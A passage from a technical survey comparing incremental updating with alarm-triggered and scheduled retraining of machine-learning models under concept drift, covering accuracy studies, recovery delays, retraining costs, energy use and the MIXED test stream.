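*Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model fixed between alarms but updates summaries of the data with each new example. Each summary represents a group of similar examples of the same class. When a detector signals a change in the groups or in the model's errors, the method refits the model on the most recently updated groups. The model can't adapt to small changes between alarms, but the data for refitting it are ready as soon as an alarm comes.

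## How accurate each is when tested side by side

Many of the comparisons so far changed both the learner and the method of keeping it current. For example, refitted forests were compared with naive Bayes using a drift detector. A fairer test uses one learner and varies only how it is kept current as new labels arrive. Several researchers have run such tests, with conflicting results.

### Learners that don't forget by themselves

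Baier and colleagues used 70,774 purchase orders from 2016 to 2018, from the German company mentioned earlier. They predicted whether the goods would arrive within 6 days, after 7 to 39 days, or later, using features such as the supplier, the type of product and the value of the order. The three classes were about equally common. Naive Bayes learned from the first 2,000 orders and then predicted the rest in chronological order.

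The static model was right about 70% of the time until around order 35,000, apart from one temporary dip. Its accuracy then dropped sharply. At about the same time, the company had started to process more of its orders automatically, which may have caused the drift. These were the accuracies over the whole stream, with Page-Hinkley as the detector:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Static model | 54.00% |
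| Updating only | 67.17% |
| Retraining after alarms only | 67.32% |
| Updating, and retraining after alarms | 69.38% |

Updating and retraining differed by about 100 of the nearly 69,000 predictions, so neither was clearly better. Doing both gained roughly another 1,400 correct predictions, probably because plain counts give old examples as much weight as new ones. If the concept changed at order 35,000, about half of the updated model's counts still came from the old concept at the end of the stream. Retraining removed the old counts, and updating let each new model learn from more than its first batch.

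Baier and colleagues then varied the number of orders used for retraining and where they came from: before the alarm ("last"), after it ("next"), or both ("mixed"). The model also kept updating in all of these runs:

| Detector and batch size | Last | Mixed | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley, 500 orders | 70.10% | 69.61% | 69.37% |
| Page-Hinkley, 5,000 orders | 68.42% | 67.57% | 66.78% |
| ADWIN, 500 orders | 68.56% | 68.49% | 68.43% |
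| ADWIN, 5,000 orders | 67.58% | 67.04% | 66.75% |

"Last" was the most accurate with both detectors and at every batch size, including 1,000 and 2,000 orders. Its lead was larger with large batches because "next" keeps using the old model until the whole batch has arrived.

This result may depend on an unusually sensitive detector. The researchers set Page-Hinkley's λ to 0.6 after a search on the first 10,000 orders, compared with 50 in the earlier example. If the test monitored individual errors, one mistake by a model with a 30% error rate would add almost 0.7 to the sum and set off an alarm. The program would then have retrained almost constantly, much like Bifet's fake detector, and the latest 500 orders would nearly always have been current. The paper doesn't report how many alarms there were, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from detecting the drift.

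Hoeffding trees also have no way to forget old data. In *Batch-incremental versus instance-incremental learning in dynamic and evolving data* (2012), Read, Bifet and colleagues compared them with ordinary decision trees trained on batches. They trained a new tree on every 500 examples and let the latest ten trees vote, weighted by accuracy. They also tested ten Hoeffding trees with ADWIN, and a nearest-neighbour method that used only the latest 1,000 examples.

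The clearest results come from artificial streams in which the examples form clusters, and the clusters either stay in place or move. These were the accuracies, with the averages over all 16 streams in the last row:

| Stream | One Hoeffding tree | Trees trained on batches | Ten Hoeffding trees with ADWIN | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters stay in place | 83.2% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
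| 50 clusters move slowly | 45.5% | 79.3% | 76.7% | 89.4% |
| 50 clusters move fast | 32.3% | 51.0% | 55.7% | 84.0% |
| Average of 16 streams | 74.9% | 77.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The single Hoeffding tree matched the batch method while the concept was stable. When the clusters moved slowly, the tree lost almost 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the batch method lost less than four. The batch method beat the single Hoeffding tree on 11 of the 16 streams.

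The batch method had ten trees, though, so part of its lead may come from combining their votes. Ten Hoeffding trees with ADWIN beat the batch method on 14 of the 16 streams. In their slides, Read and colleagues advise anyone who learns from one example at a time to find the concept drift.

The best batch size varied between streams as much as the best window did for naive Bayes. When the clusters moved fast, the batch method's accuracy fell from 53.8% with batches of 100 examples to 24.5% with batches of 5,000. On a stream where the boundary between the classes rotated slowly, the same increase in batch size raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.6%.

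### A learner that forgets by itself

Each gradient descent update shrinks the influence of old examples, so retraining has less to correct. Sawan Dasari tested this in *When to Retrain*, using 3,933 simulations with logistic regression. This study is the source of the earlier finding that retraining brought no benefit to a linear classifier that kept updating.

The artificial streams had 10,000 examples. Starting at example 5,000, the rule that determined the labels changed all at once, gradually over 1,000 examples, or back and forth every 1,000 examples. Dasari also built streams of 50,000 examples from network traffic records, to test spotting attacks, and from LendingClub loans, to test predicting defaults. Dasari added artificial changes to these streams to produce all three kinds of drift.

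The program could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. It retrained on a schedule, when the average error over the latest 200 examples crossed a threshold, after an ADWIN alarm, or never. In the main experiments, a new model came into service 11, 105 or 520 examples after its retraining began. Until then, the old model made the predictions and no other retraining could start. Between retrainings, the model either learned from every example or stayed frozen. These were the average accuracies after the drift:

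| Data and model | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, updated | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Artificial, frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network traffic, updated | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Network traffic, frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans, updated | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Loans, frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

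Dasari made 54 comparisons, covering every pair of retraining strategies for each dataset and kind of drift. A difference counted as important in practice if it exceeded two percentage points and was large relative to its variation between streams. None of the differences met this standard when the model kept updating, but 44 did when it was frozen. Half of the comparisons were against never retraining, which is easy to beat when the model is frozen, but at least 17 of the other 27 differences were still important.

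In the table, a model that only updated was 11.6 percentage points more accurate than the best model frozen between retrainings, on both the artificial streams and network traffic. On loans, its lead was only 1.1 points. But it could learn from thousands of examples after the drift, while the frozen models were retrained at most 20 times over the whole stream. More retrainings would probably have narrowed the gap.

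For frozen models, the best trigger depended on the kind of drift. These are the accuracies on the artificial streams:

| Trigger | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule was clearly best under abrupt and gradual drift. Alarms did better under recurring drift because they tend to follow each switch, which a schedule matches only by chance. However, their advantage was no longer statistically significant once Dasari corrected for the number of comparisons. On the loan data, the schedule was best under all three kinds of drift.

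These results apply most directly to linear models whose labels arrive immediately. Dasari had only three versions of each real stream, too few for reliable significance tests. The study also excluded datasets in which drift did not consistently make the classifier worse. In one collection of card payments, for example, 190 of 428 features had changed, but a classifier trained on the earlier payments did not get consistently worse, so retraining would have had much less room to improve accuracy.

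### How alarms wasted their budget

The error threshold triggered retraining too early. Dasari set it at 27% because the normal error rate was about 24%. But the error rate over a window of 200 examples has a typical random error of three percentage points, so about one window in seven would cross the threshold by chance. With the shortest of the three main delays, the program retrained frozen models an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never after it. Since 11.7 is also the average of the three retraining budgets, the program must have used its entire budget before the drift in every one of these runs.

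Small differences between streams also had a large effect on when retraining happened. In an early test that allowed five retrainings, the same threshold triggered all five before the drift on two streams and none until after it on a third.

ADWIN had the opposite problem and often raised no alarm, especially under gradual drift. Dasari set its window to 500 examples and δ to 0.002. By the formula given earlier, the error rates in the two halves of such a window have to differ by about 23.5 percentage points to cause an alarm. After an abrupt drift, the error rate of a frozen model rose from about 24% to 51%, a difference of about 27 points, which is only just enough. This may be why ADWIN caught the abrupt drift on some streams and missed it on others.

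Under gradual drift, the error rate rose by the same amount over 1,000 examples. If it rose evenly, the error rates in the two halves of the window would differ by only about seven percentage points. A longer window or a higher δ would have made ADWIN more sensitive, so the result depends partly on these settings.

A sensitive detector can also waste its limited number of retrainings on false alarms, particularly if one class is rare. On the card payments, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, ADWIN used every retraining on a false alarm in 51 of the 54 configurations that Dasari tried.

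### When a new model takes time to arrive

A budget of 20 retrainings over 10,000 examples allows one every 500. If each new model takes 520 examples to come into service, a retraining that starts at example 500 finishes at 1,020, so the program has to skip the one due at 1,000. The next starts at 1,500 and the pattern repeats, so half of the budget is never used.

The lost retrainings did surprisingly little harm under abrupt and gradual drift, where accuracy with scheduled retraining fell by less than one percentage point between the shortest and longest of the three delays. Under recurring drift it fell by 4.9 points, because each concept lasted only 1,000 examples and was half over by the time a new model arrived.

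The error threshold did much better with long delays than with short ones. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy rose from 49.3% with the shortest delay to 71.7% with the longest, slightly above the schedule's average of 70.3%. The program couldn't start another retraining while one was under way, so it used only 3.7 retrainings before the drift and had enough left to use 4.2 afterward.

The case against alarms is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest. An engineer could get the same protection by requiring a minimum wait between retrainings, without delaying any new model. *When to Retrain* doesn't test such a rule, or a schedule with extra retrainings after alarms.

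The delay made no measurable difference for models that kept updating. On the artificial streams, models retrained on a schedule were 77.0% accurate with a delay of three examples and 77.2% accurate with a delay of 2,050.

### When the same two methods rank differently

Retraining after an alarm can be more accurate than updating by gradient descent. *When to Retrain after Drift* compared the two on time-series forecasting, and the earlier example, in which updates alone led to a huge error on one dataset, comes from that test. The researchers either updated a neural network by gradient descent or trained a new one after each alarm, once enough new data had arrived. Across four datasets and two types of network, retraining with the better of two detectors gave a lower squared error in seven of the eight cases.

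Retraining gave lower errors than updates alone, but the size of the difference varied widely. On recordings of human movement, a simple network had an error of 7.1 with retraining and 412.6 with updates alone. A transformer, a more elaborate type of network, had errors of 11.0 with retraining and 22.1 with updates alone. On data from a simulated chemical plant, the simple network's errors were 1.8 and 3.7, respectively.

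Logistic regression is less prone to such unstable updates because its error on a fixed set of data has a single lowest region. Small steps can approach that region from any starting point, but they are not guaranteed to bring a neural network close to its lowest error.

Gradient descent can also adapt too slowly to drift. In the 2012 comparison, Read and colleagues ran it with default settings on two streams with a rotating straight boundary, which should suit a linear model. It was 79.5% accurate on one and 71.1% on the other, while logistic regressions trained on batches reached 93.7% and 91.8%. A step size too small for the drift could explain the gap. In the 2018 paper, Read suspected that researchers had overlooked gradient descent because it does poorly on complex data with off-the-shelf settings.

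But gradient descent was more accurate on both text datasets, with 94.9% against 88.4% on newsgroup messages and 63.8% against 54.0% on film plots. A batch of 500 texts may contain too few examples of most words to learn their weights.

Chen (2019), in *On Using Retrained and Incremental Machine Learning for Modeling Performance*, compared updating a model after every new measurement with retraining it just as often on all the measurements so far. Neither method used alarms, so they differed only in how they changed the model. The regression task was to predict measures such as response time and energy use for an auction website, a system built from web services, and a text-analysis program in Amazon's cloud. The study covered 1,360 conditions, using eight learners and many combinations of workloads and settings.

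Neither method was better overall. For the four non-ensemble learners, updating had the lower average error in 11 of 20 combinations of learner and performance measure, and retraining had the lower error in the other nine. Eight of the differences favoring each method were statistically significant and not trivially small.

The choice of learner had a large effect on whether retraining or updating did better. Retraining did better for support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between classes, and for boosting, which trains models in sequence to correct earlier errors. Updating did better for neural networks and for bagging, which averages models trained on different random samples.

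The result for neural networks may depend on how Chen updated them. The program trained the network on each new measurement 5,000 times before moving on to the next, so the network could fit the latest value very closely, which would help if successive measurements were similar. By contrast, the logistic regression described earlier took only one small step per example.

Updating also tended to do better on the website, where performance fluctuated strongly, while retraining tended to do better on the steadier web services. However, the number of drifts correlated more strongly with error for updating (0.66) than for retraining (0.45), and Chen concludes that updating loses accuracy faster as the number of drifts grows.

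The correlations are only weak evidence for this because they are rank correlations, which measure how consistently the error rises with the number of drifts, not how steeply. The drift counts are also counts of ADWIN's detections, since nobody knew when the real changes had occurred. Chen retrained on the entire history, so the new models were still trained on data from old concepts. Retraining on recent data might have been more accurate when drift was frequent.

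### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the updates remove old information. Naive Bayes with plain counts keeps it, so retraining improved its accuracy on the purchase orders. Gradient descent with a constant step size already removes old information, so retraining has little left to remove, and a new model trained on only a small batch may lose useful information.

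The size of the drift also matters. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a Hoeffding tree, all of which learned from every example. In some runs, an alarm also reset the model. They generated 500 streams of 1,000 examples from each of four artificial sources, each stream with one abrupt drift near the middle. They used three real detectors and an ideal one that always fired exactly at the drift.

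On the Sine streams, where the two classes swap and a reset discards nothing useful, a correct alarm clearly reduced the error. On the SEA streams, where the class boundary moves only a little, even the ideal detector did only about as well as no detector. The error was higher on the SEA streams where a real detector found the drift than on those where it didn't. Each reset discarded old knowledge, most of which was still useful.

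These results fit the mixed record of scheduled resets in *The Window Dilemma*. But they seem to conflict with Dasari's, where retraining didn't help the updated model even though the drift was large enough to reduce a frozen model to guessing. The length of the streams may explain the difference. Vaquet and Hinder scored their models on only about 500 examples after the drift, so a slow recovery had a large effect on the average. Dasari's artificial streams continued for 5,000 examples, long enough for gradient descent to make up for a slow start.

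Badly timed resets reduced accuracy in the same experiment. Across 36 combinations of stream, learner and detector, the error rose significantly with the number of false alarms in 26 and fell in only two. A late first alarm also went with a higher error in 23 of the 36. Repeated correct alarms could also do harm, because each reset discarded what the model had just learned about the new concept. Of the 29 combinations with enough correct alarms to test, 12 had a higher error when there were more of them.

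How often each method can change the model also affects the ranking. Dasari allowed at most 20 retrainings per stream. Baier and colleagues set no limit, and their detector may have fired very often. Chen retrained after every measurement. These are very different versions of retraining, so a result for one is a poor guide to the others.

### What late labels would change

Most of these tests supplied the true label soon after each prediction, which is unrealistic for the purchase orders in particular. The company can't know that a delivery will take more than 39 days until those days have passed. It placed about 65 orders a day, so it would make roughly 2,600 more predictions while it waited. A model retrained on the last 500 orders before an alarm would often lack their labels. A system in daily use would therefore probably be less accurate than the reported figure of about 70%, whether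 it updates or retrains.

Amekoe and colleagues delayed the labels in their tests on bank transfers and five artificial streams. They found that learning from every example as soon as its label arrived was then no longer the best option. Ordinary learners such as XGBoost, retrained on batches, predicted better than the adaptive random forest, which learns from each example in turn.

The researchers also tuned their models on the first 10% of each artificial stream. They point out that earlier comparisons that favoured per-example learning, including the one by Read and colleagues, used the same default settings for every dataset. Montiel and colleagues found that tuning raised the average accuracy of one batch-based XGBoost ensemble by 14%. But XGBoost and the adaptive random forest are different learners, so part of XGBoost's lead may have nothing to do with when or how the models were updated.

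## How fast each recovers after a change, and what it costs

After a change, retraining improves accuracy only once the new model is in service. A model that updates on every batch starts to improve with the first new label, but the old data keeps affecting its predictions for some time. Both approaches produce extra errors in the meantime, and an engineer has to weigh those errors against the computing, energy and staff time needed for a new model.

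### From the change to a new model

Alarm-triggered retraining takes five steps. The detector has to signal the change, and the program has to collect labelled examples of the new concept and train a model on them. Someone then has to check the new model and put it into service. Until then, the old model keeps making the predictions.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, calculated how long this takes in a system that tries out each new model on live data. By default, their labels arrive 800 examples after the prediction:

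| Stage | Examples that arrive meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Waiting for 1,890 labelled examples of the new concept | 1,890 + 800 = 2,690 |
| Trying the new model on a fifth of the stream, until 300 of its predictions have labels | 1,500 + 800 = 2,300 |
| Trying it on the whole stream, until 600 predictions have labels | 600 + 800 = 1,400 |
| Total | 6,390 |

The detector runs while the labels come in, so it adds to the total only if it needs more than 2,690 examples. On a stream with an artificial abrupt drift, ADWIN placed the start of the change 191 examples too late. A perfect detector would have shortened that recovery by only about 3%. The calculation excludes training time.

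### Counting the extra errors

Suppose that the influence of an updating model's old knowledge shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each example, and that its extra errors shrink in proportion. If an abrupt change adds Δ to the error rate, the model will make this many extra errors in total:

Δ + Δ(1 − α) + Δ(1 − α)² + … = Δ / α

When the error rate jumps from 10% to 50%, as in the earlier DDM example, Δ is 0.4. With α = 0.01, the updating model makes 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 extra errors.

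After a change, the old model makes Δ extra errors per example until it is replaced. DDM needed about 50 examples to detect this jump. If the program then collects 500 new examples, and another 105 (the middle of Dasari's three main delays) arrive before the new model is in service, then with Δ = 0.4 the old model makes 0.4 × (50 + 500 + 105) = 262 extra errors.

Training on stored data as soon as the alarm fires shortens the wait for a new model to 155 examples, during which the old model makes only 62 extra errors. But just 50 of the stored examples come from the new concept. The program could train a rough model on those and replace it with a full model later. If the rough model had an extra error rate of 0.1 until then, it would add 50 extra errors, for a total of 112.

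DDM took 699 examples to detect the smaller rise in error rate, from 10% to 15%, and by then the program had already stored 500 new examples. The old model makes about 0.05 × (699 + 105) = 40 extra errors, compared with 5 for the updating model.

The size of the change doesn't affect which method causes fewer extra errors. Updating causes fewer if 1/α is smaller than the number of examples that arrive before the replacement. In the first case, the two methods cause the same number of extra errors at α = 1/655, or about 0.0015. With α = 0.001, updating causes 400 extra errors and retraining causes 262.

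Naive Bayes with plain counts, which gives old examples as much weight as new ones, does much worse. If it was trained on 10,000 examples before the change, it makes about 2,800 extra errors over the next 10,000, on the same assumption about errors, and continues to make extra errors after that.

### What the calculation leaves out

The extra errors after a change can stop suddenly instead of shrinking in proportion to the influence of old examples. If the two classes swap and the model simply picks the more likely one, its answers flip once the old examples have less than half of the influence. With α = 0.01, that happens after 69 examples, so the model makes about 28 extra errors and then none.

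Fast forgetting also keeps the updating model's estimates noisy. With α = 0.01, they are always about as noisy as averages over 200 examples, while the retrained model learned from 500. If the extra noise lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the updating model loses its lead of 222 errors after 22,200 examples. If changes are further apart than that, retraining would make fewer errors overall.

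Label delay slows both methods equally. A delay of 800 examples adds 320 errors to each total, so updating causes 360 extra errors and retraining causes 582. The difference is still 222, but retraining now causes 1.6 times as many extra errors as updating, compared with 6.5 times without the delay. If staff have to approve every update before it takes effect, updating loses most of its speed advantage.

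### When the change is gradual

If the same rise of 0.4 happens evenly over 10,000 examples, the updating model with α = 0.01 stays about 100 examples behind the concept, which raises its error rate by 0.4 percentage points. Over the 10,000 examples it makes 40 extra errors, as many as after the abrupt change.

A fixed model makes more extra errors the later the alarm comes. If the alarm fires halfway through the change, the model has already made 500 extra errors, and its replacement immediately starts to go out of date. If the alarm never fires, the model makes 2,000 extra errors during the change and another 400 for every 1,000 examples after it.

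Sadeghian and colleagues tested ADWIN on a gradual drift that lasted 29,051 examples. ADWIN marked the start 15 examples late, which may have been luck, since only 0.05% of the drift had happened by then. It had already triggered 158 retrainings before the drift began, about one for every 2,300 examples.

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, compared a detector that monitors only the inputs with retraining at every step, using logistic regression. The score was log loss, which is lower for better probability estimates:

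| Data | Loss, retraining at every step | Loss, alarms | Retrainings with alarms, as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial gradual drift | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15.0% |
| Stock market | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On the artificial data, using alarms avoided 85% of the retrainings with almost no loss in performance. On the heartbeat data, the alarms came too late or not at all. Shikhman suspects that differences between patients and recordings hid the changes that mattered. The stock market result means little, because a model that always predicts 50% would have a loss of 0.693 and beat both methods. Shikhman also didn't test a schedule with equally few retrainings, so it's unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

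### A bank that needs 38 days

In some companies, checking a new model takes far longer than detecting drift. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a system that accepts or refuses transactions at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Labels typically take 10 days to arrive, and testing and approving a new model takes another 28. The bank's security rules forbid training on live data without manual checks, so the system can't update on every example.

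The data covered 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years, or about 535 a day, so some 20,000 arrive during the 38 days. Whether a detector needs 50 examples or 700 makes little difference compared with 20,000.

The bank's real model was too sensitive to share, so the researchers built a similar random forest with the bank's guidance. They trained it on the first 400,000 transactions and used the rest to test 16 ways to time the retraining. They scored each one by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

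The Page-Hinkley test scored best without delays (0.5909), and a detector called HDDM-W scored best with them (0.5871). The researchers estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so this one would amount to about 1,100. They also write that ignoring the delays overstates the benefit of drift detectors by up to 39.86%. That figure probably refers to the gain over never retraining, because the two best scores differ by less than 1%.

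With delays, a schedule was best if the bank could retrain at most seven times, and detectors were best if it could retrain more than 22 times. HDDM-W with 32 retrainings beat the best schedule, which used 136. But Simonetto and colleagues tried more settings for HDDM-W than for the schedule and compared them all on the test data, so HDDM-W had more chances to do well by luck.

After tuning the detectors, they also halved or doubled the deployment delay. Only schedules, HDDM-W and one detector that monitors the inputs still had settings among the best in both cases. A bank that speeds up its approvals may therefore have to retune its detector.

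Tuning the forest mattered more than retraining it often. In a test without delays, with a new model every 20,000 transactions, tuning once at the start raised the score from 0.5678 to 0.5887. The tuned forest still scored 0.5842 when retrained only every 400,000 transactions. Tuning again at each retraining brought no further gain.

On the Electricity data, with the same delays, keeping the original model worked better than retraining on any schedule or with any detector. With the total delay cut to 10 days, detectors did better than the original model, but only with 12 or more retrainings.

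### Is a new model worth its price?

An alarm suggests that the model has become less accurate, but not that replacing it is worthwhile. Cost-aware retraining compares the cost of replacing the model with the loss from keeping it. Suppose a company would accept up to 1,000 extra errors to avoid retraining once, and the old model makes two more errors per 100 predictions than a new one would. Retraining is then worthwhile only if the new model keeps that advantage for more than 50,000 predictions.

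*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) also considers which inputs the model has to handle. If the prices of studio flats change, a model that predicts house prices will get them wrong, but retraining it would hardly help if all the customers ask about mansions.

The method calculates the "staleness cost" of keeping a model by taking the model's errors on the latest labelled examples and subtracting its errors on the data it learned from. In both sets, it gives more weight to examples that resemble the customers' questions. It subtracts the earlier errors because a question that was always hard is no reason to retrain.

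The company also has to express the cost of retraining in errors. If five seconds of training count as 150 errors, for instance, each second counts as 30. The algorithm, CARA, comes in three versions. One retrains when the current staleness cost crosses a threshold, another when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining crosses one, and the third at regular intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data.

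Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA with random forests and many different retraining costs. These are the average accuracies on three real datasets, with the number of retrainings in brackets:

| Data | CARA, first version | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 68% (2.4) | 72% (20.0) | 73% (11.6) |
| Airlines | 60% (27.7) | 62% (24.0) | 60% (10.6) |
| CoverType | 66% (16.6) | 80% (43.2) | 76% (26.0) |

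The abstract's claim that CARA is more accurate than drift detectors on real data held when the cost of retraining was low, but not on average. CARA's total cost was much lower than the detectors'. On Electricity, it was 8% above the lowest possible, compared with 157% for DDM and 286% for ADWIN, but never retraining was only 17% above. The staleness part of these totals is calculated with the same formula that CARA uses to make its decisions, which gives it an advantage over the detectors.

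Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast future errors instead. They fit a simple regression to the past error rates of models of different ages, then use it to predict the error rates of the current model and its possible successors, along with the uncertainty of those predictions. The method retrains if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total future cost, set so that the true cost should exceed it only 5% of the time.

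Averaged over a range of retraining costs, this method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. CARA was slightly better on the seventh, which was about flight delays. The results on Electricity show why a detector struggles when it ignores costs. Here, a cheap retraining cost as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong, and an expensive one as much as getting 90% wrong:

| Method | Retrainings, cheap | Accuracy, cheap | Retrainings, expensive | Accuracy, expensive |
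|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 1.0 | 70% |
| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 0 | 65% |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 0.1 | 68% |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 0 | 66% |

In this study, ADWIN retrained too rarely when retraining used few resources and too often when it used many. It monitored the mix of labels rather than the model's errors, so the usual version, which monitors errors, might have done better. The totals also imply that each run included only about eight decisions.

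Regol and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the number of retrainings that can be worthwhile:

T − √(c / L)

T is the number of periods, and c is the cost of a retraining relative to the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. L is the largest difference in error rate between models from two successive periods. With eight periods, c = 1 and L = 0.02, the limit is about 0.9. Since this is less than one, the company should never retrain.

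In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) study when to use a fixed training budget if a company trains models and sends copies to its customers' devices. They proved that training at full power straight after an abrupt change, and then stopping, is the best plan only if a concept's expected remaining life shrinks as it gets older. If concepts that have lasted long tend to last even longer, saving some of the budget for later can be better. Their model assumes that data from the new concept are available without any delay for detection or labels.

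### Energy

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* measured the electricity that random forests used when they predicted failures in data centres. Retraining on recent data only, instead of the whole history, cut energy use by up to 25%, with little effect on the quality of the predictions. Using alarms instead of a schedule saved up to about 40%. These are the results with the best detector for each dataset, all with recent data only:

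| Data | Test period | Schedule | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze (hard drives) | 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ |
| Alibaba (computing jobs) | 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ |
| Google (computing jobs) | 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ |

The detectors used less than 4% of the energy for training and detection. A poor choice of detector did more harm than this energy use. On the Alibaba data, one detector never detected drift, and prediction quality was at least 4% lower than with the other retraining methods.

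The amounts of energy are tiny for models of this size. The researchers estimate that alarms would save about 1,000 kJ a year on the Alibaba data, which is less than 0.3 kilowatt-hours. An hour of a specialist's time would cost far more than that electricity. The percentages could matter for much larger models. However, part of the energy went into retuning the forest at each retraining, which Simonetto and colleagues found unnecessary at the bank. The energy study didn't include a model that updates incrementally.

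### Retraining, alerting staff or going back

Sadeghian and colleagues argue that an alarm should not always lead to retraining. Their framework trains a new model only if three conditions hold: a detector has fired, at least 70% of the training examples have labels, and accuracy has dropped by a set amount. If the detector fires but another condition isn't met, the framework alerts staff and keeps the old model. It also goes back to the old model if the new one does worse in the trials described above, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

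They compared the framework with simpler methods on eight real streams and five with artificial changes. All methods used Hoeffding trees that stayed fixed between retrainings. The scores below are correct predictions minus the cost of retrainings and other interventions, as a percentage of the stream. A retraining costs as much as one error:

| Stream | Never retrain | Every 2,700 examples | After each ADWIN alarm | Framework |
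|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 71.6 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| CoverType | 40.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 48.3 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| Insects, gradual drift | 40.2 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 44.9 |
| Insects, recurring drift | 17.4 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 44.4 |

With this overhead, the framework did not have the highest score outright on any of the 13 streams. The trials were a large part of the reason. Without them, and therefore without any returns to the old model, it scored higher on 11 streams. Many of the new models it rejected would have been improvements.

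The framework also needs enough time between changes. On the insect stream with abrupt drift, the changes were at least 25,497 examples apart, about four times the recovery time of 6,390, and the framework beat retraining after every alarm. Of the four streams where changes came too quickly or never stopped, it lost on three and roughly tied on one. But on one stream with enough time between changes, the framework went from winning to losing when the researchers replaced the Hoeffding tree with naive Bayes.

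Being cautious about retraining helps when it takes a lot of resources. On four streams, the framework beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and a static model, provided that each retraining was counted as a number of errors within a certain range. On CoverType, the range was 146 to 1,706 errors. Below it, the simpler methods could retrain often with little penalty, and above it, never retraining was best. A bank whose staff spend four weeks checking each model might well set the number that high, but the researchers didn't measure what retraining requires in practice.

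They also tested a simpler rule that treats each retraining as equivalent to a set number of errors. After an alarm, it multiplies the drop in accuracy by the average number of examples between alarms and retrains if the result is at least that set number. When the number was 10 or less, this rule clearly beat the framework on 10 of the 13 streams. At 1,000, it was clearly better on seven and worse on five. On CoverType, it almost stopped retraining at 1,000, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 42.5%.

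Before the artificial drifts began, the framework retrained between an eighth and a third as often as with ADWIN alone. It was less successful against corrupted data. In one test, the researchers altered flight records subtly enough to get past its data checks. In 22 of 30 runs, the framework went back to an earlier model after the corruption began, but in all 30 it scored lower than a program that simply retrained after each alarm.

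## Where incremental updating falls behind on mixed numeric and boolean data

Many streams combine numeric features, such as a payment amount, with boolean (true or false) features, such as whether a customer has used a shop before. Some of the worst published scores for incremental updating come from test streams of this kind. On one called MIXED, naive Bayes was 58% accurate when it only updated and 92% accurate when a drift detector could also reset it, though the mix of feature types explains little of that gap.

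### The MIXED stream

Gama, Medas and colleagues used MIXED in their first tests of DDM. Each example has two boolean features, v and w, and two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1. It is positive if at least two of these conditions hold:

- v is true
- w is true
- y < 0.5 + 0.3 sin(3πx), which means that the point (x, y) lies below a wavy curve

At each drift, every label reverses. The inputs look the same as before, so only the labels can reveal the change.

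The documentation for *skmultiflow.data.MIXEDGenerator*, scikit-multiflow's Python version of the generator, confirms the feature types. The program draws x and y uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes each boolean true half the time. By calculation, about 53% of examples satisfy the rule, and an option balances the classes. In one place, the documentation's summary of the rule omits the curve and implies that w alone is enough, but the original definition requires two conditions.

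### Published scores on MIXED

The most detailed results come from Barros, Santos and Barddal (2022), in *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift*. They ran three learners on streams of different lengths, each with four evenly spaced reversals. Every learner updated after each example. In a second set of runs, they added RDDM, a version of DDM that regularly discards old results so that it stays sensitive during long concepts. These are the accuracies without and with the detector:

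| Examples between reversals | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 57.6% → 90.2% | 59.3% → 90.2% | 77.6% → 95.3% |
| 20,000 | 58.3% → 91.8% | 69.8% → 92.5% | 95.5% → 97.3% |
| 400,000 | 58.4% → 92.0% | 85.8% → 94.5% | 97.4% → 97.5% |

This compares updating alone with a hybrid, because the models with a detector also kept learning between alarms. No published test on MIXED seems to keep the model frozen until an alarm, so the two pure strategies haven't been compared directly there.

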